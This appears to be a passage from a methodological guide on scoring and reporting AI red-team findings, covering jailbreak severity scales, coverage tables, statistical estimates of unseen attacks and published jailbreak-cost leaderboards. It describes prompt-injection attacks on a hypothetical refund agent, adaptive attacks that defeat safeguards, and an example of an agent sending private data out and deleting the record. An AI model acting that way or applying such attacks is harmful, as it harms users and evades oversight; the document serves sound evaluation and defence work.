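Log4Shell's CVSS score stays at the maximum because it measures the flaw itself, which is as bad as ever on any computer that still has it. Attackers also remained interested in it. Risk Based Prioritization's *Applied*, an online guide to ranking flaws, records that in February 2024 a separate scoring system put the chance of Log4Shell being exploited within the next 30 days at about 97.6%, higher than for 99.998% of all published flaws. A jailbreak can therefore be harmless even when it centres on a dangerous flaw, and a report that gave the jailbreak the flaw's score of 10.0 would badly overstate its severity.

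The 2021 case also shows why the level can go up after the calculation. A jailbreak that worked only for Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth and, if its discoverer kept it secret, 0 for discoverability. Its total could be low even though it exposes a large part of the world's servers. Anthropic's first reason for raising a level is a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software, which covers this case.

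The severity level depends on the date, so the report has to give the assessment date and list the tools the assessors compared the model with. Otherwise readers can't tell six months later whether "CJS-1" still holds. The level may have fallen because other tools caught up, or risen because somebody posted the technique online.

### The Frontier Model Forum takes up the idea

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). According to the headline, the framework grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

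The headline does not mention discoverability, the fourth axis, but the Forum may still have kept it. The headline also leaves unclear whether zero gain still ends the scoring and whether assessors are still forbidden to lower a level. The scale has clearly changed owner, which gives companies that compete with Anthropic a say in the rules. A report that quotes a severity level should name the version of the scale, since a "medium" under the July draft may not be a "medium" under the Forum's framework.

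### Adding up the axes

The scores on each axis are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. A capability gain of 4 is more than a 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Adding such scores can produce odd results. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three axes, because it helps experts do something devastating but is narrow, hard to use and secret. Another might score 1 on every axis. Both total 4 and start at the same level, though most security managers would want to hear about the first one immediately.

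There is a respectable argument for adding. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them. Suppose each point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor *k*. A jailbreak with scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* then does harm in proportion to

*k*ᵃ × *k*ᵇ × *k*ᶜ × *k*ᵈ = *k*ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁺ᵈ

and the sum is all anyone needs. On this view the two invented jailbreaks really are equally bad on average, because the devastating one will rarely get used. But the argument needs a point of discoverability to matter exactly as much as a point of capability gain, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

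Other scales have a worse version of the same problem. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, sets out a weighted sum that scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The danger of the output counts for 30% of the score, the ease of turning the technique to other subjects for 30%, the share of tested vendors whose models are affected for 25%, and the share of tested models affected for 15%. A jailbreak that gets zero for danger and full marks on everything else would therefore score 7.0, even though its output is no use to anybody. A tester might not count a model as "affected" if the output is worthless, but the formula does not rule out such a score, whereas the CJS rule on zero capability gain does.

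The simplest remedy is to print the four axis scores next to the level. CVSS users already do this with a vector string, a short code that lists the value of every metric behind a score. A manager will ask different questions about a finding scored "4, 0, 0, 0" than about one scored "1, 1, 1, 1".

### When the raters disagree

Two competent people can give the same finding different scores. Rapid7 attributes some of the problems with CVSS to assessors interpreting its metrics differently. Those metrics are fairly concrete, and some cover matters of fact, such as whether an attacker needs a login. Scoring a jailbreak takes more judgment, because the assessor has to estimate how much more it would help unknown attackers than existing tools do.

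*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to judge severity. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one detailed scenario, discussed their disagreements with a facilitator, and then estimated again. Some were much more confident than others. A red team that gives two assessors an afternoon to rate severity is unlikely to do better.

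AI judges make scoring cheaper and more consistent, but they can all be wrong in the same way. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents on a scale from L0, where the agent does only what its user asked or refuses the attacker's instruction, to L6, where it takes a chain of increasingly harmful steps. In one L6 example, an agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. A fixed program computed grades from logs of the agents' actions, and a panel of leading AI models graded the same logs. The panel mostly ranked the cases in the same order as the program, but its members shared a blind spot for the escalating chains, the worst cases on the scale, so adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped.

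Better evidence improves severity ratings more than additional judges do. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that, in automated penetration testing, every metric value in a CVSS score must cite a record of the test that supports it. If a value still needs review, the finding gets a provisional label and no computed score. The same rule would suit jailbreaks. An assessor who claims a capability gain of 3 would have to cite a comparison, such as a log of public scanners failing at the task the jailbroken model completed.

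If two raters still disagree, the report should include both scores. If one gives the refund agent's worst flaw a 2 and the other gives it a 4, the average of 3 is a score neither rater gave, and it hides that one of them thinks the shop should not launch.

### When developers grade their own failures

Testers and developers also disagree about severity for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Developers with a launch date have a reason to rate a flaw as minor, while testers who are paid per finding or want attention have a reason to rate it as severe.

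Developers usually win disputes with testers over how severe a finding is. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests many leading models before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to his organisation but "contest severity", set the repair timetable themselves, and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. A lone researcher is unlikely to be treated better than an established tester.

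The CJS rule against lowering a level gives testers less protection than it may seem to, because it applies only after somebody has scored the axes, and the developer can do that itself. An assessor who wants a low result can score the capability gain at zero, which makes a finding informational however broad, easy and public the jailbreak is. The most heated disputes will probably be about whether a score of zero is justified. Anthropic made much the same claim of zero gain about the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, when it argued that weaker models could do the same thing.

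Developers may well be right about how severe a finding is, which is the best argument for letting them score it. They can run the same task on older and unreleased models, they know which safeguards the tester did not see, and they can check how often a technique turns up in real traffic. Taking the scoring away from them would lose this information.

Resilient Cyber would rather take control of the scale away from AI companies. It argues that software vendors would face doubts about their credibility if they maintained the system that scores their own flaws, and that AI companies will too. It wants the work to go to a body such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security weaknesses, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its author is a founding member of that project, so he or she isn't neutral either. An independent owner would set the rules,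 but that would leave open who applies them to a given finding.

For a single report, it is more practical to record the dispute by giving the tester's score, the developer's score, the axis on which they differ, and a test that would resolve it. If the developer says any public tool could do what the jailbroken model did, someone can try the same task with public tools and attach the result.

Some disputes also disappear once the report separates what the testers demonstrated from what an attacker might achieve. The penetration-testing proposal caps a finding's CVSS score according to the demonstrated damage:

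| What the tester demonstrated | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Reached the flaw but got no data | 6.9 (medium) |
| Read data | 8.9 (high) |
| Changed data | 9.4 (critical) |
| Ran their own code | 10.0 (critical) |

A second score records the potential damage, so that readers can still see the worst case. In the proposal's example, a login page returns a database error that suggests a serious flaw, but the tester extracts nothing. The first score can be no higher than medium, while the second is set as if an attacker could read and change the whole database.

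A tester might get the shop's refund agent to admit that another customer's order exists, and then run out of time. It would be reasonable for the developer to call this a minor leak and for the tester to suspect that the next step is theft. Two scores record both judgments, and managers can use the gap between them to decide where to spend another day of testing.

### A baseline that moves

The most serious objection to CJS concerns the zero in the Log4Shell example. If severity measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, it falls whenever those tools improve, and those tools include other companies' AI models. A finding could drop from high to low because a competitor released an equally dangerous model, even if the developer had fixed nothing.

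Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each new model makes attackers 10% more effective than the last one did. Every release looks harmless compared with what is already available. After ten releases, attackers are about 2.6 times as effective as at the start (1.1¹⁰), although no one approved a large increase. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

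Badly protected models make the problem worse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) presents FAR.AI's tests of how much it costs to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the testers got past those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. If a model that anyone can jailbreak for $300 counts as a tool attackers already have, the company with the weakest safeguards helps determine how severe other companies' findings are judged to be. Anthropic's draft includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, but whether such a model qualifies is open to argument.

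A finding is more severe in an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw a model whose weights have been downloaded. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, tried 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time, while every leading closed model did so less than 16% of the time (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

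Anthropic defends the moving baseline by arguing that blocking what other models already offer would hurt defenders without stopping attackers. It says companies use these models to find and repair flaws in their own software, so if several other models can find a flaw, it is better that Fable can too. The Forum's report adds a commercial argument that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

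This argument is convincing for a single decision about a single model, because withholding the model does little good if the same help is available elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument in turn, which is how the 10% steps add up. The argument also treats availability as all or nothing. A criminal who could get help from a clumsier model might still get it faster, more cheaply and with fewer mistakes from a better one, and an assessor should count that difference as capability gain.

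A report can score each finding against both baselines: the tools currently available and those available on a fixed earlier date. The first score measures what this release would change, and the second measures how far the field has moved. If the first is low and the second is high, the managers are about to rely on the argument that others have already done the damage, and they should at least know this. The release rule should specify which combination of scores stops a launch.

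### Harms outside cybersecurity

CJS covers hacking, and parts of it make little sense elsewhere. For example, the shop worries that its refund agent will give money to fraudsters, but a strict assessor might score a jailbreak of the agent at zero because dishonest customers could already cheat the shop by telephone, so the jailbreak gives them no new capability. A sensible scale for the agent would grade the size of the loss, how often a fraudster could repeat it, and whether the shop could get the money back.

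For chatbots that give information, the Scale AI researchers recommend grading the request and the response separately, then combining the two grades to judge the finding. They developed the method for cyber misuse, but it carries over easily. A chatbot run by a pharmacy might produce results like these:

| Request | Response | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| How to poison someone unnoticed | Refusal | None |
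| How to poison someone unnoticed | A general remark that many medicines are toxic | Minor |
| How to poison someone unnoticed | A workable method | Critical |
| Whether two medicines are safe together | "Yes", though the combination is dangerous | Severe, with no attacker involved |
| Whether two medicines are safe together | Refusal | A failure to help |

Graders who looked only at the request would rate the first three rows as equally severe, and those who looked only at the response might miss the fourth, because "yes" looks harmless without the question. Oathout and colleagues also insist that refusing a legitimate request, as in the last row, counts as a failure.

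The severity of a request depends on more than its topic. *CyberDualEval* (2026) grades requests about software flaws on a four-level scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving the minimum answer that satisfies the request, with level 4 leaving the least. Two requests about the same severe flaw can therefore get different grades if one asks for a simple demonstration that the flaw exists and the other asks for something close to a finished attack. The same distinction is useful in chemistry, where one request might ask why a substance is toxic and another how to make a kilogram of it.

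Grading a response also requires more than a count of its forbidden content. 0DIN has extended its scoring to illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) explains that each module scores a response from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. The complete lyrics of a song and a complete recipe for a nerve agent could presumably both score 100. The response score measures how completely the safeguard failed, so the reader also needs the request score to judge how much the failure matters.

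### Keeping the worst finding visible

Averaging the scores of a system's findings can hide a severe one. Suppose the red team scores the refund agent's 12 findings from 0 to 10. Eleven are trivial and score 1, and one lets a stranger take other customers' refunds and scores 9.5. The average is 1.7. A second agent with 12 moderate findings, all scored 3, would look worse, although no one could use it to steal anything.

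An average on the CJS scale would be even more misleading, because each level is several times more serious than the one below. One critical jailbreak and three informational ones average to CJS-1, or "low". A developer could lower the average further by paying testers to find more trivial jailbreaks.

The action scale from L0 to L6 avoids this by grading an agent on the worst thing it did during a run. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* applied the scale to AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. One defence looked perfect by attack success rate alone, which was zero, but an agent it protected had still taken an action beyond the scope of its task.

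If a report gives only the worst finding, a system with one critical flaw looks the same as a system with nine. The report should give the highest severity level first, then the number of distinct findings at every level. The red team should also check for findings that combine. If one flaw in the refund agent reveals other customers' order numbers, and another lets anyone with an order number change the card that receives the refund, each might be rated medium alone. Together they let a stranger empty the refund account, so the report should list and score the pair as a separate finding.

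## How much of the possible attack space was covered

Severity scores describe only the attacks that testers tried. Release memos often address the rest with a phrase such as "we tested the system extensively", from which a manager can learn that the testers worked hard but not which attacks they tried. The four testers spent 80 hours on the refund agent, but they may have spent all of them on one kind of attack.

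Coverage is the share of relevant harms, attack methods and access routes that the red team tested. An access route is a way for an attacker's words to reach the system, such as the customer chat or a product page. To claim any coverage, the red team has to list the harms, methods and routes, then say what it did about each combination.

### A coverage table for the refund agent

The shop's testers might count a combination as tested if at least two people spent a combined 20 hours or more on it, and as lightly tested if they spent less. Any such threshold is arbitrary, so the report should print it next to the table.

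| Harm | Single message, customer chat | Long conversation, customer chat | Instructions planted in a product page, seller account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the wrong person | Tested: 30 hours, four testers | Lightly tested: 8 hours, because each attempt took 20 minutes | Untested: out of scope |
| Another customer's data revealed | Tested: 24 hours, two testers | Lightly tested: 4 hours, one tester | Untested: out of scope |
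| Insults or false promises | Lightly tested: 14 hours, one tester | Untested: no time left | Untested: out of scope |

Two of the nine cells took up 54 of the 80 hours, and four cells got none. It is useful to know why each of those four was left out, because the remedies differ. Another week would fill the cell where time ran out, but only the shop can put seller accounts in scope.

The table can't show what the team never thought of. For example, it has no column for photographs, though a customer could write instructions on a damaged parcel and upload a picture of it.

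A report should separate single-message attacks from long conversations because a model can resist one and not the other. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares 15 models under both kinds of attack. Against Claude Opus 4.5, single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time and conversations 11.16%. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Three Amazon models resisted conversations better than single messages, so testers can't measure one rate and apply a standard correction to estimate the other.

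### What each measure of coverage misses

Testers can take their categories from existing public lists. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, and OWASP publishes a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. Using shared categories makes reports easier to compare and gaps in coverage harder to overlook.

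Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launches a safety index for AI models, reports its gaps in coverage well. It sets out a taxonomy of risks and labels the parts that the index does not yet test as "future scope". The index covers four of the 15 example risks listed: offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. It does not yet test data protection or bias at all.

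A single weak attempt is enough to mark a category in a taxonomy as covered. Counting prompts doesn't solve this, because prompts vary in quality. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests of leading models, compared two sets of attacks on the same models. Of 1,000 attacks that a program had assembled at random, 63 (6%) worked reliably against Grok 4.5. Of 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen, 385 (77%) did, so the expert's attacks were about 12 times as likely to work reliably against that model.

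Counting expert hours takes skill into account only if the testers have the skills the test requires. Someone who is good at jailbreaking may get a chatbot to explain a chemical synthesis and not notice that the chemistry is wrong. The total also doesn't show how the testers divided their time.

Measuring an attack's effort in money combines wages and computing costs in one figure, which a reader can compare with what an attacker might spend. But the figure also depends on prices, so if two models have equally good safeguards and one costs half as much per query, that one will look less secure.

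Reports sometimes list the testers' languages and professions instead, to show how diverse they were. Diversity matters because people with the same training tend to try the same things. FAR.AI's 500 expert attacks all came from one person, and they were most successful in the same places as the random ones. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert had improved attacks on known weak points without uncovering different ones. A second expert with another background might have found others. But a varied team can still find the same flaw repeatedly, so it would be more informative to report how many findings came from only one tester.

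GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, a report should give several of these measures and list the hours or prompts for each cell of the table.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can learn something about the attacks they have missed from how often their findings repeat. Suppose the shop also runs a program that picks messages at random from a large fixed pool and sends them to the refund agent. It sends 20,000 messages and gets a wrongful refund 400 times. The testers group these 400 successes by underlying trick. Most of the tricks appear repeatedly, but 12 appear only once.

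The Good-Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the one-offs to estimate the chance that the next success will belong to a class nobody has seen:

*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 400 = 3%

Here *n* is the number of successes and *f*₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once. To see why this works, we can pick one of the 400 successes at random and treat it as if it hadn't happened yet. Its class would be new only if none of the other 399 successes belonged to it, which is true for 12 of the 400.

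The 3% is the estimated share of future successes that will be of a new kind, not the chance that an attack will work. The chance that any one message produces a new kind of success is 12 in 20,000, or 0.06%. The 3% also doesn't mean that the testers have found 97% of the tricks, since there could be hundreds of very rare ones left. And the estimate ignores severity, so the next new trick could be worse than all the others.

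The result depends on how finely the testers divide the classes. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the estimate to pieces of text, grouped by how many words they share. Under a strict grouping rule, nearly every piece was its own class, and the estimated chance of something new stayed close to 100%. A looser rule sorted the same data into a limited number of classes, about 191 for one task. The refund testers could likewise count every new wording as a new trick, or count all lies about being a member of staff as a single trick.

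In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest that a developer could count a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. Under this definition, which suits release decisions, two wordings that the same filter stops would belong to one class.

### From fuzzing to human red teams

Software testers already use the estimate in fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) took the idea from ecology, where researchers sample insects in a rain forest and estimate how many species they missed. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew.

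A fuzzing campaign can use the method even if it finds no bugs, by treating the parts of the program's code that its inputs reach as the classes. Since an undiscovered bug is normally in code that no input has reached yet, the chance of reaching new code is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new bug. Language models have no comparable list of parts that a tester could check for coverage.

Later studies found that the estimate can be too high or too low. Many fuzzers use the result of one input to choose the next, so they get better at finding a given error during a campaign. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who trusted them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

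The estimate can also be far too high, because one input may reach many new pieces of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the first input reaches 23 pieces, so the formula gives 23 divided by 1, a "probability" of 2,300%. The paper corrects this by counting the inputs that reached at least one piece no other input reached, instead of counting those pieces. In its tests, waiting for the ordinary estimate to fall would have wasted seven times as much time as waiting for the corrected one.

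Human red teams violate the assumptions more severely than any fuzzer. The estimate treats each success as an independent draw from the same source, but a tester who discovers a refund trick will probably try variations of it next. If those variations add 800 successes in familiar classes, the estimate falls from 3% to 1% (12 in 1,200), although the team has learned nothing about the unseen tricks. If the team instead recorded each trick only once, every class would be a one-off and the estimate would be 100%.

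Real attacks also come from a different source than the test attacks. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) restricts the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the assessor's, and the shop can't know whether that is true of its fraudsters.

Li and colleagues have adapted an existing method to estimate the chance that an AI system's next session will contain an unseen kind of failure. Developers tend to check such estimates repeatedly and stop testing as soon as the number looks low enough, so a lucky streak can end testing too early. The adapted method gives an upper limit that holds, at a chosen level of confidence, whenever the developer stops. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of an unseen kind of failure in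 the next session was below 10%. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the total needed rose to 8,943.

This method requires test sessions that resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. For accidental failures, the shop could meet this requirement fairly well by replaying a random sample of last year's customer chats, but it can't randomly sample next year's fraudsters. A report on a human exercise should therefore present 12 one-offs in 400 successes as a sign of whether the search was still turning up new tricks, not as a probability.

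### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques for FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, which puts a price on jailbreaking each model. The techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. The two sets contain 1,500 attacks, about 0.0015% of that total, so the results are only as reliable as FAR.AI's method of choosing the sample.

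The attacks tried to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so each attack was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tried on 24 others, and if it passed again, on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the exercise took several hundred thousand prompts.

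| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for the other two models are statistical lower limits and apply only to an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools.

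The prices depend heavily on the method of calculation. FAR.AI's launch announcement gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards. The full report also models an attacker who needs only one jailbreak, tests it thoroughly before relying on it, and gains little from near-copies. Breaking the same safeguards costs that attacker $206. The ranking of the models deserves more trust than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

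The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, but these zeros are weaker evidence than some of the others. AI graders scored the answers, and in a comparison with human judgments they missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the expert attacks did produce ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3, but the graders could still have missed a few in the random search.

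FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards together with the leaderboard. Version 1.0 requires safeguards good enough that no known or easily found attack of these types reliably gets the model to help in the five domains. Other developers already use all the necessary defences in their products, so a model that fails has weaknesses that its developer could have fixed with published methods. Passing does not rule out other weaknesses. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and it held back some of its attacks.

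FAR.AI intends to add new models as they come out, which it will need to do often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, but it measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Nobody can convert these percentages into FAR.AI's prices, because a successful attempt may unlock one answer or answers across a whole domain.

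### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

FAR.AI fixed all of its attacks in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but its wording didn't depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because running them at the scale of thousands of attacks would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. They also tested the models only in chat, not as agents with tools. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence about fixed attacks in chat, but not about adaptive attacks or attacks on agents.

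Safeguards can fail much more often against attackers who adapt than against fixed attacks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a safeguard that keeps a fixed attack's success rate close to zero can still fail about one time in three once the attacker adapts. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences against prompt injection (instructions that attackers hide in material an AI system reads) did well on fixed tests but failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks.

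Both papers propose a new defence, which looks better if older ones fail. The 50% also comes from 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable, and would presumably be lower on ordinary cases. But other researchers have found the same pattern. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises one study in which adaptive attacks got past 12 defences and another in which they got past all eight defences tested.

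*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that researchers test their defences inadequately. Some reuse lists of malicious prompts from earlier papers, and others run a general-purpose attack program with too little computing power. In older branches of machine-learning security, the most effective attack on most defences was one that a person wrote after studying the defence.

Fixed attack sets remain useful for comparing models and for retests, but a report has to say whether its attacks were fixed or adaptive. For adaptive attacks, it should also say what the attackers knew about the defence, what they could see and how many tries they had. For example, the adaptive attacker in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* knew how each defence made its decisions and could query the agent for up to ten rounds, which is fewer tries than a professional refund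 thief will make.

### Wording the claim

A coverage claim should name the combinations tested, the effort spent on each and the kind of attack, and should give what was left out the same prominence. For the refund agent, "we tested the system extensively" could become:

> Four testers spent 54 of their 80 hours on single chat messages that sought wrongful refunds or other customers' data. They spent 12 hours seeking the same things in long conversations, and 14 seeking insults or false promises in single messages. They adapted their attacks to the agent's replies but could not see its logs. A program also sent 20,000 messages from a fixed pool, and 400 of them obtained a wrongful refund. Twelve of the tricks used in those 400 appeared only once, so further testing would probably find new ones. All testing was in English. Nobody tested seller accounts, instructions planted in product pages,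 or uploaded photographs, so these results do not show whether the agent is safe against them.

The statement takes a minute to read, and it lets the managers choose between paying for a test of the product pages and launching with an agent that doesn't read them.

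## What few or no successful attacks can show

Suppose the shop repairs the refund agent and runs a retest. A program sends 300 new messages, each an attempt to get a wrongful refund, and all of them fail. This doesn't show that the attack success rate is now zero, though the managers may be tempted to think so. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder in a medical journal, criticises surgeons who made a similar inference, treating a series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications, as proof that a technique was safe. It refers them to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, which shows how high the risk could still be after such a series.

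### The rule of three

Let *q* be the chance that one message succeeds, and assume that it is the same for every message and that the messages are independent. The chance that all *n* messages fail is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The higher *q* is, the luckier the testers would have to be to see no successes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *q* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

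(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 messages, the formula gives a 95% upper limit on the success rate of 0.99%, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 retests of the same size would produce no successful attacks.

But a fraudster can try more than once. At a success rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 tries, as many as the testers had, it is 95%. So the clean retest can't rule out a better-than-even chance that a fraudster succeeds within 100 tries.

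The limit rises fairly slowly if a few messages do succeed:

| Successes in 300 messages | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Zero successful attacks in 300 messages is statistically close to one, though managers may see a large difference. The developer also can't fix the flaw behind the one success and then report "0 in 299", because the fix creates a new version of the agent, which needs its own 300 messages.

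The upper limit depends heavily on the assumption that the messages are independent tests. Suppose the 300 messages were ten tricks, each in 30 wordings, and all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together. The shop has then in effect run only ten tests, and the upper limit is 26%.

Analysts can also be too pessimistic if they add up the limits from separate tests. Suppose the shop sends 300 messages in each of five languages and none succeeds. The upper limit on the success rate in each language is 1%, and the limit for a fraudster who tries once in all five is also about 1%. Adding the five limits would give 5%, but if all five rates were 1%, the 1,500 messages should have produced about 15 successes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* counts this compounding of pessimism among the rule's main shortcomings.

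### From messages to hours

Human testers usually report their effort in hours, and the same reasoning applies. If they find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*T*. Finding none in 1,000 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000 hours. At that rate, if 10,000 people each spent ten hours attacking a popular product, a total of 100,000 hours, they would find 300 universal jailbreaks.

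The same reasoning applies to money. A team that spends $30,000 on a search and finds nothing can conclude, with the same 95% confidence, that a discovery costs more than $10,000 on average. FAR.AI's lower limits for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are of this general kind.

All of this assumes that an hour of attack is equally productive no matter who does it or when. Real attackers learn, so somebody in their 900th hour knows which approaches nearly worked. They also share what they find, so after one person posts a jailbreak, thousands of others can use it within minutes, however little time they have put into searching.

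Some attackers start with a working attack. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A success rate from private testing would have been useless for predicting attacks on that model unless the testers had first tried public jailbreaks.

The rate can also fall because testers tend to find the easy flaws first, many members of the public are less skilled than a professional red team, and the developer can repair flaws and close accounts during the 100,000 hours. Many of the 300 discoveries would also be of flaws already found. The figure of 300 is best used as a warning against treating 1,000 clean hours as proof of safety, rather than as a prediction.

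### How low rates grow with repeated tries

The last two columns here show what Gray Swan's one-attempt rates for chemical and biological weapons would lead to if every attempt were independent:

| Model and subject | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, chemical | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
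| GPT-6.2 Sol, biological | 3.3% | 29% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

With one attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra looks about four times as secure as Gemini 4 Neon against chemical requests. After 100 attempts, the gap narrows to attack success rates of 76% for Astra and nearly 100% for Neon, both too high to be reassuring.

But real attempts aren't independent, as Gray Swan's own contest suggests. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 messages per person, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. If each message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent only 100 would have had a 94% chance of breaking a safeguard at least once. In fact, only 1,179 people (26%) ever did.

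Many participants probably gave up after a handful of messages, which would explain part of the gap. Break rates also varied by model, from 0.3% to 11.4%. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, although later messages in a conversation build on earlier ones. The successful participants averaged 133 breaks each, which suggests that they reused what worked.

Suppose 100 fraudsters each have a 1% chance of success per try. If each tries 100 times, about 63 of them will succeed. If instead ten are experts with a 10% chance and the other 90 have no chance, the average rate is still 1%, but only the ten experts will succeed. The first calculation, which assumes independence, overstates the danger from a typical fraudster. But it badly understates the danger once an expert posts the trick online, because all 100 can then use it.

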